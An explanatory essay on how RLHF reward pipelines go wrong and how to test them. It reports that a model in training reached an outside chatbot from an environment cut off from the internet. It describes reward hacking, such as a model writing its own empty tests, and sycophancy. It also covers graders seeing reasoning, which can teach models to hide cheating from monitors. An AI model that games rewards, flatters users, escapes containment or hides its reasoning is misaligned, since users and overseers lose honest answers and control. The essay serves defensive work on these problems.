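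### Why a good reward model makes the error worse

Suppose true quality and the reward model's score each follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is c. The best agent for the normal objective then raises the average score by 1/β and the average true quality by c/β. If the score's sign is reversed, each average falls by the amount it would have risen.

Improving the labels and the reward model also increases the damage a sign error does. With β = 0.5, a poor reward model with a correlation of 0.3 raises true quality by 0.6 when the sign is right and lowers it by 0.6 when the sign is wrong. For an excellent one with a correlation of 0.9, the change is 1.8 in either direction. Reversing a reward model that produced pure noise would do no damage.

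In 2019 two sensible precautions had this effect. Because of the rule about explicit text, the reward model learned to recognise such text, and the reversed reward then made it the target. The KL penalty kept the output readable.

One response is to design the system so that no single error can turn it towards the worst outcome it knows about. Putting a floor under the score is a simple way to do this. Suppose the starting model writes acceptable text 84.9% of the time, dull text 15% of the time and explicit text 0.1% of the time, with scores of 0, −1 and −6. With β = 0.5, the best agent writes explicit text this often:

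| | No floor | Floor at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | about 1 time in 140 million | about 1 time in 6,400 |
| Reversed sign | 98.8% | 0.4% |

With the floor, the reversed agent mostly writes dull text, because the reward no longer distinguishes dull from explicit. But the floor also removes most of the reward's power to suppress explicit text when the sign is right. A separate filter can make up for this by, for example, pausing the run when too many rollouts are explicit. The filter needs its own code and tests, because if its output were added to the reward, the same sign error would reverse it too.

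### Graders that see too much

Training can go wrong even with a correct reward formula if the grader receives the wrong text. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often want to keep that reasoning away from the grader. If the grader marks down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop mentioning it and carry on cheating. People who monitor the reasoning then lose a useful warning.

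Anthropic has accidentally exposed models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the reward function more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the company's disclosures. In about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error let the reward function see this reasoning. The error was limited to office work, tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

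Anthropic had already found a different error in Opus 4.6 that exposed the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because the company had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that the first accident should have led Anthropic to change its process before the second. It suspects that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Redwood is speculating from outside the company, but its explanation is consistent with the error appearing in only some kinds of task.

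It is uncertain how much harm the exposure did. It gives people less reason to trust these models' written reasoning, and later models can inherit the problem if developers start training them on the old models' reasoning. But one of Redwood's researchers guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. A larger cause may be that Claude models don't sharply separate reasoning from answers, so rewarding good-looking answers also changes the reasoning. Anthropic's safety argument for these models did not depend much on reading their reasoning.

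### Graders that see too little

The opposite fault is central to a dispute over the 2024 study by Wen and others, which reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. Another group of researchers set out to build on the study and reran its code. They accepted that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and one of them had worked on Williams and colleagues' experiments with user ratings. But after reading the code, they doubted whether the 2024 study had shown this happening by accident.

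In the main task, the agent read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The critics noticed that their retrained agents gave the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. Even before reinforcement learning, the study's published model answered B in 88.5% of cases. They traced this to two faults:

- The code cut each story to 482 tokens before the agent saw it, although the model could read 4,096. For most questions, the part that remained did not contain the answer.
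- The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the agent's argument, but never the story. It could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but had no way to check it.

An agent in this position can only guess and then invent support for its guess. In a second task, on programming, the code truncated problem descriptions at 384 tokens, so about 30% of them lost some text.

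When the critics ran the original code, they reproduced the original result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the agent reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose substantially along with the reward.

Wen and others replied that many training programs cut long inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to read a long text, and they cited earlier research that did the same with human judges. The critics answered that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the 2024 paper did not mention cutting inputs short or withholding the story.

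The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since some raters are hurried. It is weaker for the agent, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer questions about it.

However, the critics' own results don't support the strongest version of their case. When they put both faults back into the new set-up, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer language model or the added reasoning must therefore explain some of the difference. The critics also reran only one version of one task, because each run occupied eight large processors for about three days, and they did not repeat the tests with human judges. The original study is still evidence that a pipeline with these faults can train a model to mislead people, but it is weak evidence about pipelines without them.

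### Tokens, padding and truncation

A story that the code cuts to an eighth of the permitted length is easy to spot once someone looks. Many format faults are smaller. A language model receives text as a list of numbers, one for each token, and software has to shorten long texts, fill short ones up to a common length with padding, and mark where each answer ends. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project from scratch and listed more than 20 such details that affect the result. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that the project used.)

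One common shortcut is to use the end-of-text marker as padding too. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so it also ignores the marker that ends each example, and the model never learns to stop at the end of the summary. If the reward model already favours long answers, the two faults reinforce each other.

The same shortcut can make the software read the score in the wrong place. A discriminative reward model computes a number at every token, but only the number at the end-of-text marker is meant to count. Huang and colleagues find that position by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one. In one example, the reward model's outputs over the last few tokens were:

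| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | end-of-text marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The correct score is 0.65. If the end marker doubles as padding, the search finds the marker, steps back to the question mark and returns 0.24. Stepping back one more token would return −1.83. Outputs before the end marker are almost always negative, but they vary between answers, so an agent can train on them for a long time before anyone suspects they are meaningless.

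Padding also has to go on the correct side. The agent continues from the last token in its input, so prompts need padding on the left to keep that token from being a blank. When training the reward model on prompts with their answers, Huang and colleagues put the padding on the right. Code that handles both cases can easily apply one case's rule to the other.

They are also careful about truncation. The limit for a Reddit post in their project was 512 tokens. If a post is longer, their software removes the last paragraph instead of cutting mid-sentence, which in one case shortened a post from 519 tokens to 449. This loses more text, but what remains reads like a complete post. Summaries also need a suitable length limit. The human-written summaries used for fine-tuning had at most 53 tokens, while some in the comparison data had 169. If a developer based the limit for both datasets on the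 first, the ends of longer summaries in the second would be cut off, and the reward model would learn from texts that differed from the ones raters had judged.

Spacing matters because a word with a space before it is usually a different token from the same word without one. Huang and colleagues end each prompt without a space and begin each summary with one. They also found that the 2020 paper's formula for the starting weights of the scoring layer did not match OpenAI's code. Following a published description exactly can therefore introduce a fault into a reward model.

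Another fault comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. With dropout on, the same model gives the same text a slightly different probability each time. The KL penalty and PPO both depend on ratios of these probabilities, so the penalty becomes unreliable and PPO can become unstable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off at every stage.

### Scores on the wrong scale

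Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model's scores so that the scores for the starting model's outputs had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Other parts of their code relied on this scale. For example, a continuation with no full stop in the right place received a fixed reward of −1, which put it one standard deviation below average.

If a new reward model's scores average −5 and the code skips the rescaling, a continuation without a full stop still gets −1. That is four points better than average, so the agent learns not to finish its sentences, even though neither the reward model nor the penalty is faulty on its own.

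This mistake is easy to make when the reward model changes during training. The 2019 team started the scoring layer from new random weights each time it retrained its reward model. Each new model had its own zero point and scale, so the code had to measure the average and variance of the rewards again. If it had kept the old values, the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward would have jumped at each update.

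### Tests to run before training

Most of these faults have a quick test. Whoever runs it should write down the expected result first, because nearly any number looks plausible afterwards.

| Fault | Test | Result that should block the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward | Put known good and bad outputs through the complete reward code | The bad outputs get more reward |
| Reversed KL penalty | Compute the penalty for a text that the agent favours more than the starting model does | The reward goes up |
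| Dropout left on, or the wrong starting model loaded | Compare the agent with the starting model before the first update | The KL divergence is clearly different from zero |
| Grader sees a withheld field | Change that field and nothing else | The score moves |
| Grader misses a field it needs | Swap that field for one from another example | The score stays the same |
| Text cut too short | Turn the grader's tokens back into text and read it | The end of the prompt or answer is missing |
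| Padding or score position wrong | Score a text alone, then in a batch with longer texts | The two scores differ by more than rounding |
| End marker ignored | Sample 100 outputs from the fine-tuned model | Many run on to the length limit |
| Old rescaling values | Score fresh outputs from the starting model | The average is far from 0 or the variance far from 1 |

Developers can detect a reversed sign by scoring twenty pairs of outputs, each with one output known to be good and one known to be bad. If the reward model ranks 90% of such obvious pairs correctly, it should get about 18 right, while reversed code would get about two. The bad outputs should include examples of whatever the instructions forbid most strongly. The test has to use the final number that the training algorithm receives. The 2019 bug affected the KL penalty as well as the reward, so it was probably in code that ran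 after the reward model produced its score, and a test of the reward model alone would have passed. Developers can also make one small update to a copy of the agent and check that the better output of a pair has become more likely, which also catches a sign error inside the training algorithm. They should repeat the test whenever they retrain the reward model.

**Exact grader inputs.** Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. If 8% of inputs contain the fault, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, at a rate of 0.01%, 100 random inputs have only a 1% chance of including a faulty one, and a 95% chance would require reading about 30,000.

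Sampling by stage and by task improves the odds of finding an error. If all the faulty episodes in that example fell in the last 1% of training, they would make up 1% of that stage, and 300 inputs from it would give a 95% chance of finding one. Whoever reads the sample must also know what it shouldn't contain, because someone who doesn't know that the reasoning should be hidden won't recognize its presence as an error. The sample has to come from the tokens that the grader receives, since a log of the original text would look complete even if the software cut most of it.

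**Changing a field.** Reading inputs takes time, so Redwood also proposes a test that software can run on thousands of rollouts. The test rewrites only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes. If a grader always gives the same score to the same input, any change reveals a leak. A generative grader's scores vary between runs, so the change must be larger than that variation. Suppose repeated scores of the same input have a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 200 rollouts, the average difference between original and altered versions has a standard error of 0.5 × √2/√200 = 0.05, so an average shift of 0.15 would be detectable, at three standard errors. Developers should calculate the average shift separately for each kind of task, because a leak in a few tasks can be too diluted to detect in the overall average.

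The reverse of the same test, pairing one argument with different stories, would have exposed the missing stories in the 2024 study. If the argument's score stays the same, the reward model is not using the story.

Before using human labels, Ziegler and colleagues tested their whole pipeline with a simulated rater. They trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and had it choose among continuations as a person would. Because they knew the true reward, they could see whether training raised it. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, a 124-million-parameter agent did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. They could also estimate the best possible reward at each KL divergence, and so measure how far training fell short of it.

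A run like this needs no raters. If the sign is wrong, the true reward falls from the start. Reading some of the outputs is still worthwhile, because a person notices explicit or broken text that a review sentiment classifier might score as ordinary.

Small runs miss faults in tasks that are added to the training mix later. They also miss faults that appear only with long inputs, unless the test includes texts as long as the real ones. Redwood makes a similar point about reading inputs, which is that a developer may not have a representative set of tasks until a full model has been trained. Some of the tests therefore have to continue during the main run.

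Redwood guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Maintaining the process as tasks change adds to the cost, but the total is still small compared with the cost of a large training run.

OpenAI has since proposed making such checks a condition of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning and have both people and AI agents review the training data. The rule about graders helps only if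 someone tests whether they can see the reasoning.

### Who can stop a run

In 2019 the raters were probably the first people who could have noticed the explicit text, if the run was collecting labels at the time, but they had no way to act on it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater stop the training, much as the Andon cord in Toyota's factories lets any worker on the production line call a halt on seeing a defect.

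Pauses waste little enough training time to justify letting raters trigger them. One half-hour false alarm a day would waste about 2% of the training time. Hostile raters could pause the run repeatedly, but that would draw attention to their accounts. It is harder to tell raters what counts as a defect, because some projects deliberately collect bad outputs. With an ordinary four-way choice, a rater who sees four explicit continuations can only pick the least bad one. A button marked "all of these are unacceptable" would help, and software could pause the run when use of the button rises sharply.

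Raters also need to see current outputs to know when to stop a faulty training run. With batched collection, they see no outputs while the agent trains, so the developer has to send them a small sample at regular intervals or rely on automatic monitoring.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows that noticing a problem may take less time than stopping it. The problem was a gap in containment rather than a fault in the reward. A model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes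 OpenAI as saying that this led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

In November, OpenAI announced a central halt system for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the wider approach. Several layers of protection back each other up, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release.

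Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how the halt works. Each research job gets an identification number and sends it with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with the central system whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, the software refuses the job's requests, whatever the job's own code does. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If the central system fails, the software refuses every request.

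The location of the check matters most for reward errors. Many teams write research code and change it constantly, and one such change reversed the reward in 2019. The same edit could also break a stop mechanism in that code. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models, which has far fewer versions to keep correct.

The 35 seconds begin only when a researcher or monitoring system orders a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The article also notes that OpenAI has not published how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. In the September incident, a working halt system would have fixed the failed automatic stop, but the reviewer would still have had to judge whether stopping was right.

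Developers can list in advance the events that pause a run without discussion. For reward errors, the list could include known bad outputs scoring higher than good ones, a KL divergence far outside its planned range, and a surge in raters' complaints. The guidelines that The Indian Express describes take this approach to dangerous behaviour, with an alert that pauses the run and notifies a person on call at the same time. They also recommend storing the agent's transcripts where nobody can alter them. After a pause, the team can find from those records when the fault began, restore a version of the agent saved before then, and rerun the failed test before training resumes.

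## Combining several reward signals without side effects

Large training runs add several rewards together, and the combination can teach the agent something nobody wanted even when each reward is sound and its code passes every test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the qualities the company rewards in ChatGPT's answers include being correct, helpful and safe, following the company's published principles, and pleasing users. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

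### How a small weight can decide the outcome

Suppose a developer gives 90% of the weight to a quality score and 10% to a prediction of how much users will like the answer. Someone asks for an opinion of a weak business plan, and the agent writes two answers:

| Answer | Quality | Predicted approval | 0.9 × quality + 0.1 × approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8.0 | 3.0 | 7.50 |
| Flattering | 7.9 | 6.0 | 7.71 |

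Both signals are accurate. The honest answer is slightly better, and users do prefer the flattering one. But the quality scores differ by only 0.1, while the approval scores differ by 3. After weighting, the differences are 0.09 and 0.30, so the flattering answer gets the higher combined reward.

The effect on the agent can be large. Suppose the starting model flatters 10% of the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. By the formula for the best agent under a KL penalty, training on the quality term alone would lower that share to about 4%, while training on both the quality and approval terms would raise it to 48%.

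A signal's influence therefore depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies between outputs. If two signals are independent, the variance of their sum is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²,

where each w is a weight and each σ a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for quality and 2 for approval, approval accounts for 83% of the variance despite its 10% weight. The balance can also shift during training without anyone touching the weights. If quality had a standard deviation of 1 at the start, when the agent's answers were uneven, approval accounted for only 5% of the variance then. As the agent learns to write consistently good answers, the approval term decides more and more of the comparisons.

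### Rescaling and gating the signals

Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when several rewards are added together first, this rescaling can erase differences between the totals. For example, a group might have two outputs, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one output passes neither test and the other passes one, the rescaled rewards are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other output passes both tests, the rescaled rewards are the same, so the agent gets no extra credit for the second pass.

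The same division can magnify the effect of a tiny weight. If two outputs tie on quality and differ only in approval, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether approval has a weight of 0.1 or 0.001.

GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them. In the business-plan example, the honest answer then gets 0.9 × 0.71 − 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.57 and the flattering one −0.57, so the weights have their intended effect. GDPO also rescales the totals across the whole batch, which does not change their order. *Two is better than one* (2026) also rescales each reward separately. Without rescaling, a reward for the model's own confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on training as a reward based on voting among its answers, purely because the two had different scales.

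However, separate rescaling can amplify noise. If the quality scores differ by 0.1 only because the grader is noisy, rescaling makes that difference as large as a real difference in quality. Developers need to know how much a grader's scores vary when it scores the same output twice.

Raising the weight of a neglected reward signal may not improve the model's score on it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to write formal models of processes, with separate rewards for syntax, meaning and ease of understanding. When the researchers raised the weight on syntax from a third to 60%, the syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662. They suspect the outputs' syntax was already so similar that the algorithm could learn little from the differences.

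Liu, Dong and colleagues found that agents often maximise whichever reward is easiest, regardless of how the rewards are weighted. They use a gate, which withholds the easy reward unless the agent also meets a harder goal. For example, an agent might be rewarded for a short answer only if the answer is also correct. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a method for image generators that rescales each reward separately, uses gates that depend on the prompt, and adds a veto against reward gaming.

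A gate works only if the main signal gives faulty outputs clearly lower scores. The flattering answer above scored 7.9 for quality, so it would pass any reasonable threshold and receive its full approval reward.

### What a reward for hearts did at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such a signal on real users. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a message with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to that prediction. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and each reward applied to its own set of prompts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

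| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one, so the models learned to end conversations. In one example, a model answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day.

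The reward model predicted hearts accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users actually gave. But hearts were a poor measure of a good conversation. The model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. The researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues suggest that future work count hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

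### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes users noticing that it agreed with them even when it should have pushed back.

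OpenAI published two explanations for the sycophancy that followed its GPT‑4o update. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May attributes it to the combined effect of several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger. Memory also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

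OpenAI did not publish the weights or say what the main signal was, so outsiders can't check this explanation. It is plausible, however, because the effects of small changes in the same direction multiply. Suppose a model flatters 2% of the time, the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, and each of three changes raises the relative reward for flattery by 0.1. Each change multiplies the odds of flattery by e, or about 2.7. One change raises the share to about 5%, which a tester could easily miss, while all three together raise it to 29%.

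OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

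The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings were to be expected whether or not the answers had improved. Similarly, the version that Meta trained with the heaviest weight on hearts did best in Meta's live test.

OpenAI watched early use for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

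OpenAI then changed its release process so that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality can block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would revise how it uses feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

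OpenAI did not promise to stop rewarding thumbs-up ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated user ratings support this caution. Using thumbs-down ratings is easier to defend because, as OpenAI notes, they usually mean something went wrong.

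### A reward for nerdiness and a habit of goblins

OpenAI let users choose from several personalities as one remedy for sycophancy. Training for one of these personalities produced a different side effect, which OpenAI describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

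The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality users could select whose system prompt called for playful language. Those responses accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses combined. If the model had picked up the habit from an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

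OpenAI then looked for the cause in the training rewards. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the bonus. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but at least 21 are needed to produce 76.2% (16 of 21). If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward and the 21 datasets were independent, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 75 audits. The comparison was enough to show which of many rewards to suspect, but it can't isolate the effect of the word itself, since an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways.

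### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. The absolute rates could still differ greatly, since a rise from 1% to 5% with the prompt and a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% without it would both be fivefold.

OpenAI describes a loop that could then have strengthened the habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention creatures, so creatures become more common in the model's rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the next model to imitate them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. On further investigation, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of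 frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The reused examples may explain this, but OpenAI's account does not separate their effect from the effect of rewards during GPT-5.5's own training.

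Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the creatures immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. Outsiders found it in Codex's published code before OpenAI explained it.

In a controlled experiment, the system prompt used in training affected how far such a habit spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small language models on answers that mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. The model trained with a "playful mentor" prompt largely kept the habit to that prompt, mentioning goblins 62 percentage points more often with it than on average with others. When the training prompt was the generic "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts.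 Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers with the generic prompt and in 51% with others.

In the experiment, a playful prompt alone kept most of the habit from spreading, while examples attached to a generic prompt spread it widely. Rollouts from a special personality could therefore do more damage than the original reward if they end up in a general fine-tuning set. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on small models, whereas OpenAI saw the habit transfer during reinforcement learning.

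Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy. While training a model with one prompt, they penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour when it had no system prompt. Llama's goblin rate with other prompts fell from 51% to 6%, while the rate with the training prompt rose slightly to 64%.

The same penalty helped in reinforcement learning. Without it, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming problems by writing its own empty tests, which it did in 42 to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2%. Its accuracy with the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy was only 40.7%. Penalising changes outside the intended personality seems worth trying for developers who are training one.

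### Two failures at different speeds

| | GPT-4o update | Goblin habit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice and respond | Rollback began four days after release started | About four months from the first clear signs to retiring the personality |
| Visibility | Obvious in many conversations, and potentially harmful | One odd word at a time, often harmless |
| What the metrics missed | Offline and A/B tests looked good, and none measured sycophancy | No test score fell and no training metric jumped |
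| Who noticed | Expert testers had vague doubts, then users complained | Users, a safety researcher and later many employees |
| Remedy | Return to the previous version | Remove the reward, filter the data and add an instruction to the next model |

In both cases, people noticed the problem before it showed up in the metrics, but they described a general impression rather than a specific fault. Testers said GPT-4o felt off, and users called GPT-5.1 too familiar. The GPT-4o problem was more serious but easier to undo, because OpenAI had a sound earlier version to return to. Rolling back GPT-5.5 would only have brought back GPT-5.4, which had the same habit.

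### Testing the mixture

A developer who adds a reward signal should first train with it alone, to learn what it encourages, and then test it in the full mixture. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a suitable design, with four planned training runs that share the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware, and differ only in their active rewards. One uses random rewards, to show which changes come from training itself. Before training, the researchers tried to cheat their own draft reward and found three ways to do it.

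Testing every combination of five new signals would take 32 training runs. Training once with all five and once with each signal left out takes six. Leaving a signal out can also reveal more than adding it alone. In the example with three changes, adding one to the original mixture raised flattery from 2% to 5%, but removing one from the full mixture would lower it from 29% to 13%.

During training, the developer should log the total reward, along with each signal's average and its spread within each group of outputs. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to reinforcement learning on small budgets, Verma (2026) advises checking each signal first whenever the reward rises and test results fall. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy dropped.

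**Matched outputs.** Developers can make OpenAI's goblin audit stricter by changing only the suspected trait in a few hundred answers and scoring both versions with every signal. The same kind of edit exposes a reward model's bias towards length or formatting. If replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little bug in your code" lowers the score from the Nerdy reward and no other, that reward is the source. To test for flattery, developers can add a sentence of praise. Multiplying each signal's average difference by its weight and adding the results shows whether the combined reward favours the trait.

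Penalising an unwanted trait requires knowing which trait to look for. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model search for such traits during training. Every five steps, it read 32 rollouts, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores, and described any undesirable trait that the reward model seemed to reward. A second model then deducted 0.5 from an output's reward for each listed trait the output showed. Without these penalties, about 60% of an AI counsellor's replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story by a fiction-writing model contained the word "galactic". The counsellor's final score on an outside test was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them.

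Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that targeted the habits they had found. The agent then exploited mostly different habits, so a single repair does not replace continued checks. These checks can miss rare habits because the method acts only on a habit that appears for at least two of the 16 prompts. A habit in 10% of outputs meets that condition in about 84% of checks, but a habit in 1% of outputs meets it in only about 4%.

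A tester's doubt should stop a release until someone has investigated it. The tester can save the conversations that felt wrong, and colleagues can write 100 similar prompts and compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Such a test would clearly show a rise in flattery from 2% to 29%. At least one release test should measure something that training did not reward. The previous version should stay ready to restore.

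**Records of reused outputs.** Developers should keep provenance records for model-written examples as well as human labels. Each record should include the model that wrote the example, the system prompt, and the rewards and weights active at the time. Developers can then trace a faulty reward's influence into datasets already in use for the next model. Filtering by word is a poor substitute. If a faulty reward encouraged mentions of goblins, raccoons and pigeons, a search for "goblin" would miss examples that mention only the other two, while a search for all creatures would also remove legitimate mentions of frogs.
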